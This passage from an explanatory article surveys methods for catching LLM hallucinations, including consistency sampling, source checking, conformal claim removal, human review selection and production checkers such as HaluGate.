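A consistency test would have missed many of these errors. When all eight extra samples matched the original answer, 15% to 23% of the answers were still wrong, depending on the model. These unanimous cases accounted for nearly two thirds of all errors for Qwen3-8B, but only about one in eight for Llama-3.1-8B, whose samples disagreed much more often. The invented example, in which 40% of errors were repeated, falls between the two.

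Reviewers' earlier decisions can help choose which cases to review next. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that assigns each drug to one of a patient's successive courses of treatment. The system estimates confidence from how often doctors agreed on similar cases, and sends the least certain patients for review. In a simulation, this method reached a 5% error rate with 28% less review than selecting patients by the model's stated confidence, and 46% less than selecting them at random.

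*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that accuracy rose fastest with the first small amounts of human review. A company with few reviewers can therefore start by checking only the riskiest answers, then move the cut-off to include more as staff become available.

A person should review some answers whatever their score. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared the labels two models gave to patients' messages. Agreement was fairly reliable when both models recommended self-care, but not when both recommended an urgent review by a clinician. The study recommends human review for all messages labelled urgent or emergency, even if the models agree.

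### Using both kinds of check

To save on searches, a system can run a consistency test first and check against a source only the claims on which the answers disagree. This works for confabulations, which tend to vary between answers, but in the invented example 76 repeated errors would not be checked.

Also checking the accepted answers against a source would improve accuracy considerably. Suppose a good source exists for all 774 of them, and the checker has the average catch and false-alarm rates given earlier for Reader A (66.6% and 10.9%). If it does equally well on repeated errors, it would flag about 63 of the 94 wrong answers and 74 of the 680 right ones. Of the remaining 637 answers, 95% would be right, compared with 88% of the 638 accepted under the stricter consistency cut-off.

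The two results together also suggest what is wrong and what to do next:

| Source check | Samples | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Agree | The answer is right, unless the source or the checker is wrong | Accept it |
| Supported | Disagree | The model is unsure of a fact in the source, or the question has several right answers | Accept it with a quotation from the source, or ask the user what they meant |
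| Not supported | Agree | The source lacks a true fact, the search missed it, or the model is repeating an error | Search again, then send it to a person |
| Not supported | Disagree | Probably a confabulation | Withhold it, or write a new answer from the source |

If the source contradicts the answer, checking whether the source is reliable and up to date is more useful than another search. If the budget covers only some claims, it makes sense to check the disputed ones, those with serious consequences, and a random sample of the rest.

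*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two signals to decide how much to search for evidence. The first is how strongly a model prefers "true" to "false" for a claim. The second is how consistent the model's explanations are. The model explains the claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false, and an NLI model measures how much the explanations contradict each other. If the model is certain and its explanations are consistent, the system answers from the model's memory. If only one of these holds, it runs a targeted search. If neither holds, it searches repeatedly until it has enough evidence.

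With GPT-4o, this system beat four other fact-checkers on three benchmarks. Its lead was largest on false claims that required several facts to check, where its F1 score (which combines precision and catch rate) was 0.76, against 0.68 for the next best. But if the model is confident in a false claim, the claim can still pass without any search, so this design is risky where repeated errors would do serious harm.

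### Removing claims with conformal methods

Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole answer, a program can delete its doubtful claims. Conformal methods choose the cut-off so that the remaining text meets a stated error rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect answers to n calibration questions, split them into claims, and have each claim labelled true or false.
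2. Give every claim a score, such as the probability that a source entails it.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which every claim scoring above it is true.
4. Sort these n cut-offs and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate.
5. In new answers, delete every claim that doesn't score above the chosen cut-off.

Suppose one calibration answer contains a true claim scored 0.9, a false one scored 0.6 and another true one scored 0.4. Its cut-off is 0.6, which removes the false claim but also the true claim scored 0.4. With 99 calibration answers and an α of 10%, the program uses the 90th lowest of their cut-offs.

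The guarantee is that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the new questions and answers are exchangeable with the calibration ones, which roughly means both come from the same source in the same way. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the true rate for one particular cut-off could easily be 6 points higher or lower. About 1,000 answers would reduce that margin to 2 points.

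An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If 40 of 100 filtered answers are empty, 50 contain only true claims and 10 contain a false one, the set meets the 90% target, but one in six of the non-empty answers has an error. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets left many answers empty or without enough information to answer the question. They recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the error rate among them.

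They also tested what happens when new answers differ from the calibration ones. Accuracy could fall below the target, especially in maths, when they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered a smaller model's answers. It also fell below the target when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate but left many more answers empty.

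A small entailment model can serve as the scorer, since it did about as well as prompted language models. Chen and colleagues estimate that it needs over 100 times less computation, although their figures for a single scoring call give about 30 times less than gpt-oss-20b. Averaging five replies from the larger model, as they did in earlier tests, may explain the difference.

Deleting claims can also leave disjointed text. A language model can smooth it out, but this may introduce new false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out this risk and proposes calibrating how the model samples its answers instead. Another option is to make doubtful claims vaguer, as in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026). For example, "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" could become "Sotorasib targets a KRAS mutant". The vaguer claim is less informative but still useful, and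 it remains true if the model has named the wrong mutant.

### Checks in working products

Companies have built both kinds of check into products. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a production service that uses an NLI model alongside tools that find names and mark suspect passages. A decision tree combines the results, and a further step rewrites the faulty text.

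*Token-Level Truth*, from the open-source project vLLM, which makes software for running language models, describes a checker called HaluGate that runs only on questions that ask for facts. One model marks every suspect word or phrase, then an NLI model removes false alarms and labels the kind of problem. The first model needs little compute, and it can flag too much because the NLI model removes some of its mistakes before they reach the user.

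A customer-support assistant described by NVIDIA scores each reply against the company's policy and the customer's question. If the score is too low, the assistant either apologises that it can't help or passes the conversation to a human agent.

Velsof, a software company, reports using semantic entropy on its critical services, with a separate cut-off for each customer. Its system draws three samples at a temperature of 0.7 and takes about 1.6 times as long to respond. The company says the system caught about 71% of the hallucinations that an older method had missed, but it gives no false-alarm rate, so the figure is hard to interpret. Three samples will often agree by chance.
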